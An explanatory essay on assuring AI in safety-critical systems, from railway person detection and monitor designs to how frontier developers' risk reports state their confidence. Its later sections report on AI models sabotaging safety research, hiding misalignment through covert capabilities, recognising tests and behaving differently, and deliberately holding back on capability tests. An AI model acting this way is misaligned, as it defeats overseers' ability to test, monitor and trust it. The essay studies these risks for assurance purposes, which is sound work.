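The network misses 1% of frames in every row, so we can infer almost nothing about the hazard rate from its accuracy alone. Even this model is too optimistic, because it assumes the network is equally likely to recognise every person. If the network never recognises one person in 200, perhaps because of unusual clothing, the hazard rate is at least 5×10⁻⁶ per hour, however well the network recognises everyone else.

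The developer should therefore count encounters rather than frames. To stay below 10⁻⁸ hazards an hour, the network has to miss fewer than one encounter in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 encounters without a complete miss, by the rule for failure-free tests. A million labelled frames, at 50 per encounter, cover only 20,000 encounters. If the network missed none of them completely, they would support a rate of 1.5×10⁻⁷ hazards an hour, which is in the range for SIL 2.

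False alarms make the target harder to reach. If the network falsely detects a person in one frame in 10,000, a train that brakes at the first detection will make 3.6 emergency stops an hour. The designers will probably require several detections in a row before the train brakes. That filters out brief false alarms, but the train may then fail to brake for a person the network detects only now and then.

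Other protection may cover only some of the cases. Suppose the railway adds a radar that stops the train for anything standing on the track. The radar cannot distinguish a person lying between the rails from the track, and one person in 100 is lying down, so the train depends on the network alone once in 100,000 hours. Engineers have proposed several ways to use AI in safety functions, and the proposals differ greatly in how they handle this case.

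### Spending part of the failure budget on the model

IEC 61508 gives software errors no share of a function's permitted failure rate, because it assumes the tasks it requires will make them rare enough. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, think this cannot work for a learned model, whose errors are too common to neglect. They propose treating the model as a source of random dangerous failures and giving it part of the permitted rate. If the railway allots half of its 10⁻⁸ hazards an hour to hardware, the model may cause at most 5×10⁻⁹ an hour.

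Khlaaf objects to measuring software by methods made for random failures, because those methods don't uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. Both positions are partly right. The network's errors have a rate in a stated environment, so that rate belongs in the sum. But a second copy of the network will miss the same people, and the rate will change if the railway runs the train on a line with different scenery.

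If the radar stops the train for everyone except people lying between the rails, the network has to miss fewer than one in 1,000 of them to keep the hazard rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, instead of 300,000, and a railway could stage them with dummies. The real target would be stricter, because this calculation leaves no allowance for radar or brake failures. The average miss rate is of little help, because a network that missed 30% of people lying down and hardly anyone else could still have an overall miss rate well under 1% but would cause 3×10⁻⁶ hazards an hour.

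Braband and Schäbe would prefer to calculate a model's error rate by analysing the model. Their example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured value, which follows a normal distribution in each group. If the averages are 0 and 10, the standard deviation is 1 and the dividing line is at 5, about one object in 3.5 million falls on the wrong side. But if one object in 1,000 comes from a population with twice the standard deviation, the error rate rises to about one in 150,000. A sample of 1,000 objects has a 37% chance of containing none from that population. Braband and Schäbe accept that in practice someone would have to justify the assumed distribution, and a camera picture has millions of measured values instead of one.

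Braband and Schäbe also consider using a service record as evidence. They call for 3×10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3×10⁸ for SIL 4. Reaching the SIL 4 figure would take 34 years with 1,000 trains running day and night. They conclude that few developers will collect so many hours, so someone will still have to examine the model. Retraining the network would also restart the count.

### Integrity levels for the AI itself

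Another proposal keeps the familiar list of tasks but adds to it when the AI's task is more complex. Diemert, Millet, Groves and Joyce (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, start with the SIL that the hazard analysis assigns. They then rate the complexity of the AI's task by its input entropy (roughly, how varied the inputs are) and by how non-deterministic its outputs are. They combine this rating with the SIL to get an "AI-SIL", which developers can use to choose methods for building and checking the component. A network that reads one pressure sensor would therefore need less work than one that interprets camera images, even if a failure of either would do the same harm.

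This is a sensible way to direct effort, since conventional levels don't account for how hard the task is. But like the software requirements for a conventional SIL, the extra tasks don't establish how often the component will fail, which here means how many people the train will fail to detect. Braband and Schäbe mention an earlier proposal for an AI-specific failure rate, λ_AI, but complain that its author never defined it precisely.

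A higher AI-SIL helps the person lying between the rails only if one of the extra tasks leads somebody to photograph people lying down. If the engineers give the network a lower SIL because the radar provides protection, the AI-SIL falls too, and the network gets the least scrutiny for the one hazard the radar can't detect.

### Putting the AI behind a monitor

Many designers would rather not depend on the network. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, describe a well-known design in which a simple monitor checks a complex component's output and blocks it when it is outside a safe range. The developer can then use conventional methods to build the monitor to a high integrity level, and build the complex component, here the AI, to a low one. As with ASIL decomposition, this depends on the two not failing together. Skoglund and colleagues add that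 the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, or that component keeps some of the safety requirements.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, want to assure the whole system without assuring the AI. In the first of two situations they distinguish, the equipment already has an independent safety function, such as the chemical plant's shutdown system. The plant can let an AI run the reactor to improve yield and fall back on the old control program if a new monitor detects that the AI is performing badly. The developer has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the shutdown system. They treat any remaining problems as reliability issues, which need less rigorous assurance.

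That is a little too generous, because the accident rate also depends on how often the shutdown system has to act. With one emergency in ten years and a pfd of 5×10⁻⁴, the reactor bursts once in 20,000 years. If the AI lets the pressure pass 20 bar once a year, the reactor bursts once in 2,000 years, even with the same shutdown system. The fallback to the old program is meant to prevent this, so the plant needs good evidence that it works.

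The other situation has no separate safety function. The monitor and the old control program then have to keep the system safe together, and the developer has to support three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system is leaving its limits and hands over control before it becomes unsafe.
2. The old program can avoid danger once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old program from doing so.

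How fast the system changes matters a lot here. A reactor may take minutes to overheat, but a car can leave its lane in about a second.

If the radar is the monitor, the first claim is false for the person lying between the rails. Improving the radar's software would not help, because the information never reaches it. Winther and Fredriksen admit that "we are stuck" where AI is the only realistic way to perform a safety function and nobody can assure it well enough. They advise looking for a different design first, such as having cars keep to their lane by following a cable buried in the road. The railway could fence the track, which would reduce the number of encounters for both the network and the radar.

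### What a monitor caught and missed

Yang and Wang built a monitor that checks a neural network's output. It enforces a rule that when the network has classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it should detect that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network used. In 100 ordinary simulated scenarios, it raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the safety requirement in 31, and the monitor detected 29 of those.

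The monitor caught the glare failure because it had been tracking the pedestrian and detected that somebody close to the car had vanished without leaving the area. It missed two failures in which the network had labelled the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence, because the rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians.

Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule, that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. The rule is useful for testing and retraining because a simulator records where the pedestrians are and can check the labels against that record. A car on the road has no such record, and it would hardly need the network if it had another reliable way to identify pedestrians. Without a second source of information, the monitor in the car can't enforce the rule.

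The detection rate of 93.5% is also uncertain because it is based on only 31 failures. A 95% confidence interval for the share of failures that the monitor misses extends up to 21%. These figures apply to difficulties that Yang and Wang chose, which may not match those that drivers meet.

### How to argue for the network itself

Where no monitor can cover a hazard, the network itself needs a safety argument. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for making one, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each producing evidence and part of the safety argument. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) describe and adapt these stages in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

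For the train, the first stage would set the scope and give the network its safety requirement, for example to detect at least 999 in 1,000 people lying on the track in time to stop. The second turns this into something that machine-learning engineers can build towards, such as how many of the 50 frames the network may miss and how many false alarms it may raise. The third covers the data, which should meet four criteria:

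- They are relevant, for instance because they come from the same type of camera as the train's.
- They are accurate, so that the labels are right.
- They are balanced between the different kinds of case.
- They are complete, so that they cover the whole operating domain, including people lying in snow or in the dark.

The developers train the model in the fourth stage and check it against the requirements in the fifth. In the last stage, they integrate it into the train, test it in realistic scenarios and log its errors. If the model fails its checks, they go back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more pictures.

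AMLAS makes it harder to overlook the person between the rails, because someone has to justify that the data are complete. But it takes the safety requirements from the rest of the project and assumes they are correct. If the hazard analysis omits people lying down, the developers can complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

Imrie and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards instead of labelled examples. Their simulated vehicle has to reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The learned program controls the whole vehicle, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. A simulator replaces the data, so the developer has to show that it reproduces the real world accurately enough. The collision requirement shows how easily a claim can be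 misworded. It says that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle on any mission "with probability of 0.1", which presumably means that the probability of a collision must not exceed 0.1.

### How the standards classify AI and divide the work

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international report on the subject. It gives information rather than requirements. Its classification scheme has two scales, one of which classifies usage by what the AI does.

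| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system without automatic decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
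| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so well that it has no effect on it |

The other scale classifies the technology. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods, so the report makes no recommendations for any usage level except D, where the existing standards apply whatever the technology. Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the learned model is more likely to be Class II or III.

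The train's network is at Level A1 because it decides when to brake for someone the radar can't see. The outcome then depends on whether it belongs in Class II or Class III. A developer who believes that 3,000 staged tests are enough will choose Class II, while a sceptic who doubts that the test dummies resemble people will choose Class III. The scheme makes this disagreement explicit but can't settle it, and it sets no hazard rates.

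The AI that runs the chemical reactor is probably at Level C, because the report's example for that level is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The scheme permits learning during operation only at Level D. Winther and Fredriksen see continued learning as one of the main benefits of their design, but to claim it under this scheme, they would have to show that the AI has no effect on the safety function.

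For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800; ISO, 2024) covers the safety requirements, data, design, testing and evidence for AI. It is used alongside ISO 26262 and includes a clause on applying that standard to AI systems. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function, its non-AI elements, and any part of the AI system that isn't itself a learned model, such as a program that prepares the sensor data. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models in it. If the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras, developers also need ISO 21448, which deals with hazards caused by inadequate sensors or specifications when nothing is broken.

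### A worked case: estimating a battery's charge

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied this division to a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging, and in the worst case the battery overheats uncontrollably or releases gas into the passenger compartment. Their design adds a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the neural network under ISO/PAS 8800. They then reviewed typical sensor failures, such as a constant offset or a signal stuck at one value, and decided which the monitor could handle and which the neural network had to handle.

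They tested how faulty inputs affect an existing network that estimates the charge from the last 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. In each test, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle, covering 62 bits of each input. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. This order was not obvious from the data, since fixing a bit at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the others, yet temperature faults affected the estimates least.

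The timing of the errors was also hard to foresee. One stuck bit in the voltage had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, because until then the bit's correct value was the same as its stuck value. A test with a nearly full battery would not have revealed the fault.

The experiment also raises a question about the monitor, which in the general design receives the same input signals as the AI. If the voltage sensor sticks, it gives the network a false reading on its most sensitive input and may mislead the monitor at the same time. The temperature reading might still give a warning, but a separate voltage sensor would be safer. Skoglund and colleagues leave the evaluation of the monitor to future work.

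The case also does not produce a hazard rate. The model's training data came from only six discharge cycles, but overcharging happens while the battery charges. Skoglund and colleagues believe their results also illustrate what would happen during charging.

### A statistical alternative from BMW

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) find the existing standards insufficient for a car that drives itself while its driver looks away. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes the method BMW used to develop and gain approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

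Their main criticism of ISO 26262 is that it expects developers to resolve every error they find. Suppose a car has to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. Enough testing will always reveal cases in which it fails. The developers can make these rarer but never eliminate them, and ISO 26262 doesn't allow for a known, small failure probability unless it comes from random hardware faults. The standard also assumes that the specification is safe. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed doesn't count as a malfunction.

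ISO 21448 covers imperfect sensors and suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its components. Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already set these targets. Without them, the engineers responsible for a neural network don't know how often it is allowed to fail.

A lane-keeping system can have a simple limiter, built to ASIL D, that prevents violent steering. An attentive driver can correct gentler mistakes, so one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and the manufacturer can demonstrate that rate in road tests. At Level 3 automation, the driver may not be watching, and demonstrating an acceptable failure rate by road-testing the whole car would take a large fleet many years.

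BMW's method calculates the risk of the whole system from data on its parts. The engineers list the scenarios in which the car could do harm and design redundant systems for them. They estimate the uncertainties in each scenario from experiments, field data and expert knowledge. A computer then simulates the scenarios many times with random variations, and a sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties affect the risk most. The engineers address those by improving the design or collecting more data, and they continue to monitor the cars after release.

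One example shows how much testing this can save. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Starting from a uniform prior, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as

p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002.

If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

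p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1×10⁻⁵.

Testing the three sensors as one unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

Nearly all of that saving comes from the assumption of independence. Suppose thick fog hides the pedestrian from both the camera and the laser scanner in one encounter in 10,000. The fog would raise the failure probability to about 1.1×10⁻⁴, ten times the calculated figure, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters would include it. Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step, and their method includes a separate analysis of how the sensors' performance depends on shared conditions. They also warn that their numerical examples are not fully realistic.

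Voting does not help with a hazard that only one sensor can detect. If the train used this rule with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and only the camera detected a person between the rails, the other two would outvote it. The engineers would have to let the camera start the brakes alone in such cases and accept more false alarms. BMW's approach has the advantage that a simulation would show this problem before anyone was hurt, but only if an engineer thought to include people lying on the track.

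### Standards still in preparation

TR 5469 serves as interim guidance while ISO and IEC prepare its successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect systems with AI, and AI as a development tool. Developers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance on the same subjects. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives application examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

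Aviation's standard for machine learning is also unfinished. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on machine learning in aircraft and ground systems. Its main document is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the document in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists it as a draft. Reports with supporting information and use cases, and one on the gaps that reinforcement learning leaves, are due in mid-2027.

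王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that China has started a further standards project for cars, with joint leaders from China and the United States. Li Bo, a researcher at the Chinese institute for automotive standards, wants it to turn general principles into measurable limits. For automated driving, Li gives a limit of one failure in 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems for different scenarios. That is 10⁻⁴ an hour, ten times the upper end of the range for SIL 1. The committee has to define a failure before anyone can divide the figure, because this rate would be alarming if every failure endangered someone but unremarkable if the car handled most of them safely.

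## What developers claim about frontier AI models and with what confidence

Li Bo's limit for automated driving has a number but no agreed definition of a failure. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has published safety conclusions since 2025. By contrast, these describe possible disasters in detail but give their probability only in words.

### Three conclusions set against the parts of a claim

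In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the model will contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk. Misaligned actions are those that go against the developer's intentions, such as quietly undermining safety research.

The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models and four kinds of catastrophe. Anthropic rated two risks "very low but not negligible": sabotage, and people using its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". For new types of such weapons, it wrote "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

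In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic replaced the sabotage category with "misalignment in high-stakes settings". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

The table compares three of these conclusions, as Anthropic summarised them, with the seven parts of a claim in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026.

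| Part of the claim | Sabotage (2025) | New types of weapon (February 2026) | Misalignment (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Risk that the model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe | Risk that moderately resourced groups make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour |
| Limit | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | "Low" | "Low" |
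| Duration | A date, early summer 2025 | None, but a new report every three to six months | A date, 15 July 2026 |
| Conditions | Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of the time | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" |
| Doubt about the value | Moderate confidence in supporting claims | "Substantial" | Included in the rating |
| Doubt about the duration | None given | None given | None given |
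| Doubt about the conditions | None given | None given | Limitations described in words |

Anthropic discusses many more doubts in the body of the reports, but a reader who sees only the conclusion doesn't learn how large they are. The dates are also less useful than a stated period of validity would be. Readers can't tell how long an assessment of the risk on 15 July will stay valid, and a company can change its models and safeguards within weeks.

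In the February edition, Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can argue that withdrawing its own would change little, even though the total risk is high. Anthropic discusses both but gives each category a single rating in its summary.

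### What "very low" means

Anthropic does not attach a probability to any of the ratings in its February summary. It does give priority to types of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, for example by raising its probability from 2% to 3%. This threshold helps define how serious the sabotage would be, not how likely it is.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written about the August edition, knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he concludes that the final judgement has to rest partly on feel, and he would lean towards "medium".

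Readers can learn only a limited amount from verbal ratings of sabotage risk. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, called the risk "very low but not negligible". Two months later, its *Alignment Risk Update* called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. "Very low" must therefore cover a range, but nobody outside the company knows how wide it is. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the rating in the summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the document that accompanies their release, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The summary gave no number that might have exposed the mistake.

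In August, the company also revised a past rating. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic now considers the risk from known types of weapon in February to have been "low" instead of "very low", and connects the change to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard. The February rating had depended on the safeguards working, which was partly false. Stating the probability of an unnoticed fault in the safeguards would have warned readers about this kind of error.

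The August rating for misalignment also combines risk and uncertainty. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is reasonable if the rating describes expected harm. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and gives the other 5% to a chance of 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from that 5%. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell this case from one in which the assessor is sure the chance is 1 in 2,000. More research might reduce the risk estimate in the first case, while the developer would need a safer model or better safeguards in the second. The February wording for new types of weapon is more useful in this respect because it gives the uncertainty separately.

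### How verbal claims combine

In the August argument, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects many situations. It supports this with four other claims. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training methods designed to produce misalignment, and the methods actually used to train its models, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

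Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and that each figure updates a starting belief of 50%. If the four sources of evidence are independent, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds:

1 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.667 = 0.028.

That is a probability of about 2.7%, which most people would call very unlikely. If the four sources only repeat each other, the probability stays near 20%.

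They do share one assumption, that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to act against the company's wishes without anyone noticing. Anthropic calls such capabilities "unlikely" too, and acknowledges, according to Mowshowitz, that many of its other claims would fail if the models had them. If "unlikely" again means 20%, and the evidence is worthless in that case, the probability of undiscovered misalignment becomes

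0.8 × 0.027 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.12,

or more than four times the earlier figure. The percentages are invented, and Anthropic may have had much smaller ones in mind. Publishing them would let a critic redo the calculation.

### What a complete claim would look like

With invented figures, a complete version of the August conclusion might read:

> In the six months from 15 July 2026, the probability that Mythos 5 or Model 2 takes a misaligned action that eventually causes more than 1,000 deaths is at most 1 in 10,000, with 90% confidence, provided both models run under the safeguards listed in this report.

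The six-month limit applies to when the model acts. The word "eventually" includes deaths that happen after that period, since a model could damage safety research in August and the deaths might follow years later.

The claim also shows why a company might hesitate to publish numbers. Under the worst-case formula, a reader who knows only these two figures has to allow for a probability of 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1, or about 10%. A company might describe the probability as "low" on the same evidence, which sounds better than 10%.

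### What outside reviewers made of the confidence

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these conclusions. In its review of the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "low". Anthropic had written "very low", but neither side had defined its terms, so nobody can tell whether METR thought the risk was higher or meant the same thing. METR did explain one disagreement, which slightly reduced its confidence. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious, although it considered this unlikely.

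The February rating for automated research received a harsher review. METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options for the company's internal surveys of how people use the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticised the rigour of the overall argument.

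METR agreed with the claim but in effect rejected the case made for it. Its agreement rested on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August edition. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up the result as doubt about the methodology and agreement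 that the risk is low.

The most informative disagreement was over a numerical threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic treats it as an early warning if using AI to do the research doubles the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that the company saw some acceleration by mid-July but thought it was still less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

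Because the limit is a number, both sides know exactly what they disagree about, but they still lack a precise measurement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If the best estimate of the acceleration is 1.8 and the true figure could easily be 1.4 or 2.3, "below two" is only a little more likely than not. The company would need to state this uncertainty along with the estimate.

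Outsiders can't easily check the measurement either. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the acceleration, but according to Mother Jones the company redacted the most important evidence from their published report because it could help competitors. METR's access also depends on Anthropic's cooperation. The research organisation GovAI welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

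### Why the missing parts are hard to supply

The conditions are difficult to state because people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. The shutdown system has a list of demands, and its developer can estimate how often each will occur. Anthropic can observe how its own staff use Claude Opus 4.6, but admits in the February edition that it knows less about exactly how others use it, including governments, technology companies and the general public. Customers can also connect the model to new tools at any time, and nobody can give the proportions of demands for uses that don't exist yet.

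Some users also deliberately look for harmful uses. Suppose one request in ten million gets a model to give dangerous help. A test series of 100,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 1% chance of including one. But an attacker doesn't choose requests at random, and can repeat or share one that works. The failure rate in random tests is therefore almost irrelevant to misuse. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 excludes threats in which deliberate human harm plays a central role. This makes the sabotage claim easier to support, and the company assesses some kinds of misuse separately.

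No failure record supports the limit on the probability of a catastrophe. People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic describes. By the rule for failure-free operation, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, with models that stayed the same.

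Models may behave differently in tests and in use, which would make the tests weaker evidence. The August edition lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports the company's concern that this could make behavioural tests less informative about alignment.

Testing can raise confidence that a model is safe only up to a limit, however many tests are run. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, a 15% chance that it is unsafe in a way tests would reveal, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe but behaves well whenever it is tested. If the model passes every test, the assessor can rule out only the 15%, so confidence that the model is safe can't exceed 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or about 94%.

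Tests of what a model can do have a similar weakness. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but one that fails may be incapable, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Kumari adds that a model might hold back, because somebody told it to or it chose to. A claim that a model is unable to do harm therefore needs evidence that the testers got its best performance.

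Tests can also become too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had "saturated", meaning that the models did so well that the tests could no longer measure improvement. The company then used historical problems from its own work, leaving out those that an earlier model solved reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3% of these problems and Model 2 found the cause of 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would reach about 85%. These figures show how far each model is from a measurable limit, which "low" does not. They don't give the probability of a catastrophe, and the 85% is a judgement.

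### The argument for guarding the model

Better tests might solve some of these problems, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone would still not be enough for high-risk systems. In the June 2025 revision, they write that critical industries often need confidence that a system will fail less than once in a billion demands. As with aircraft, tests can't establish a rate that low, so engineers in those industries also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

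Nobody can follow a frontier model's internal workings in enough detail to predict what it will do outside its training examples. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers can't currently rely on keeping faults out of the model. They also regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

An AI company could reply that it has far more data than an aircraft maker, since a popular chatbot may receive several billion requests in a few days. The rule for failure-free tests requires about that many to support a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. But someone would have to recognise every failure, and a terrorist's request may look exactly like a student's.

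Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the model as little as possible. As in the monitor designs for cars, they surround it with simpler systems that can stop it or limit the damage. If one of these systems itself needs AI, for instance to recognise other cars on the road, another should monitor it, and so on until the last is a conventional system that engineers can fully assure. They contrast this "dependability" view with a "trustworthiness" view, in which developers try to assure the model itself through careful training and testing. They accept that many systems need some of both, but complain that supporters of trustworthiness often don't realistically assess the possible harm or the confidence needed.

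The approach works well when someone can define the failure. If a model pays a company's bills, a short program can reject any payment above 10,000 euros or to an unknown account, without analysing why the model attempted it. But no short program can determine whether an answer about chemistry helps a doctor or a poisoner. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves note that this strategy needs well-defined safety requirements, because a guard has to detect an error before it can act.

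For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on resilience, which means limiting harm, recovering from it and learning from it. For example, a bank can refund a customer after an AI system makes a wrong payment. Resilience doesn't directly apply to the catastrophes in Anthropic's reports, because nobody can recover from some of them. For those, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using resilience methods to detect early warnings and near misses, so that people can intervene in time. An early-warning limit such as Anthropic's doubling threshold fits this idea, but only if someone can tell when the company has crossed it.

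### Safety cases adapted to AI

Even a well-guarded model needs an argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety cases can provide one, but not in their traditional form. An aircraft's safety case assumes a precise specification, a stable design and known ways to fail. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and the owner of a system built on that model may not control when the supplier changes it.

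Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, sort the parts of an AI safety case into types. Their claims can assert a property, state a constraint or concern a capability. They distinguish five types of argument, including comparison with another system and reasoning from risk, and seven families of evidence, from experiments and expert opinion to formal methods and data from operation. A real safety case may mix the types. Templates set out how to connect the claims, arguments and evidence, and four reusable patterns address problems that recur with AI:

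- Developers discover new abilities during evaluation and have to revise the case.
- Nobody knows the correct answer, so developers compare the system with an existing one.
- The model changes after approval.
- A decision depends on whether a measured risk is above a threshold.

These patterns handle uncertainty mainly through the choice of claim and through updates. For example, Lee and colleagues apply their method to a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Nobody can say for certain which bid deserves to win, so nobody could check a claim that the system is right 99% of the time. A claim that it is no worse than the current process is easier to support. If human evaluators agree with each other on 88 of 100 bids and the system agrees with them on 90, that supports the comparison, but the evaluators and the system may share the same mistakes.

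A comparison also inherits any flaws in its baseline. Lee and colleagues note that many of the systems or people that developers use for comparison have never been formally certified. A frontier developer's claim to add little risk to what competitors already cause has the same weakness, because the total risk could be unacceptable even if the claim is true and well supported.

Thresholds replace "low" with a limit that people can check, but the developer still has to say how sure it is that the measured value is below that limit. To deal with how long a claim stays valid, Lee and colleagues want to link claims to current measurements, so that a change in the model or its results prompts a review of the argument. This suits frontier AI better than a promise that a conclusion will hold for five years.

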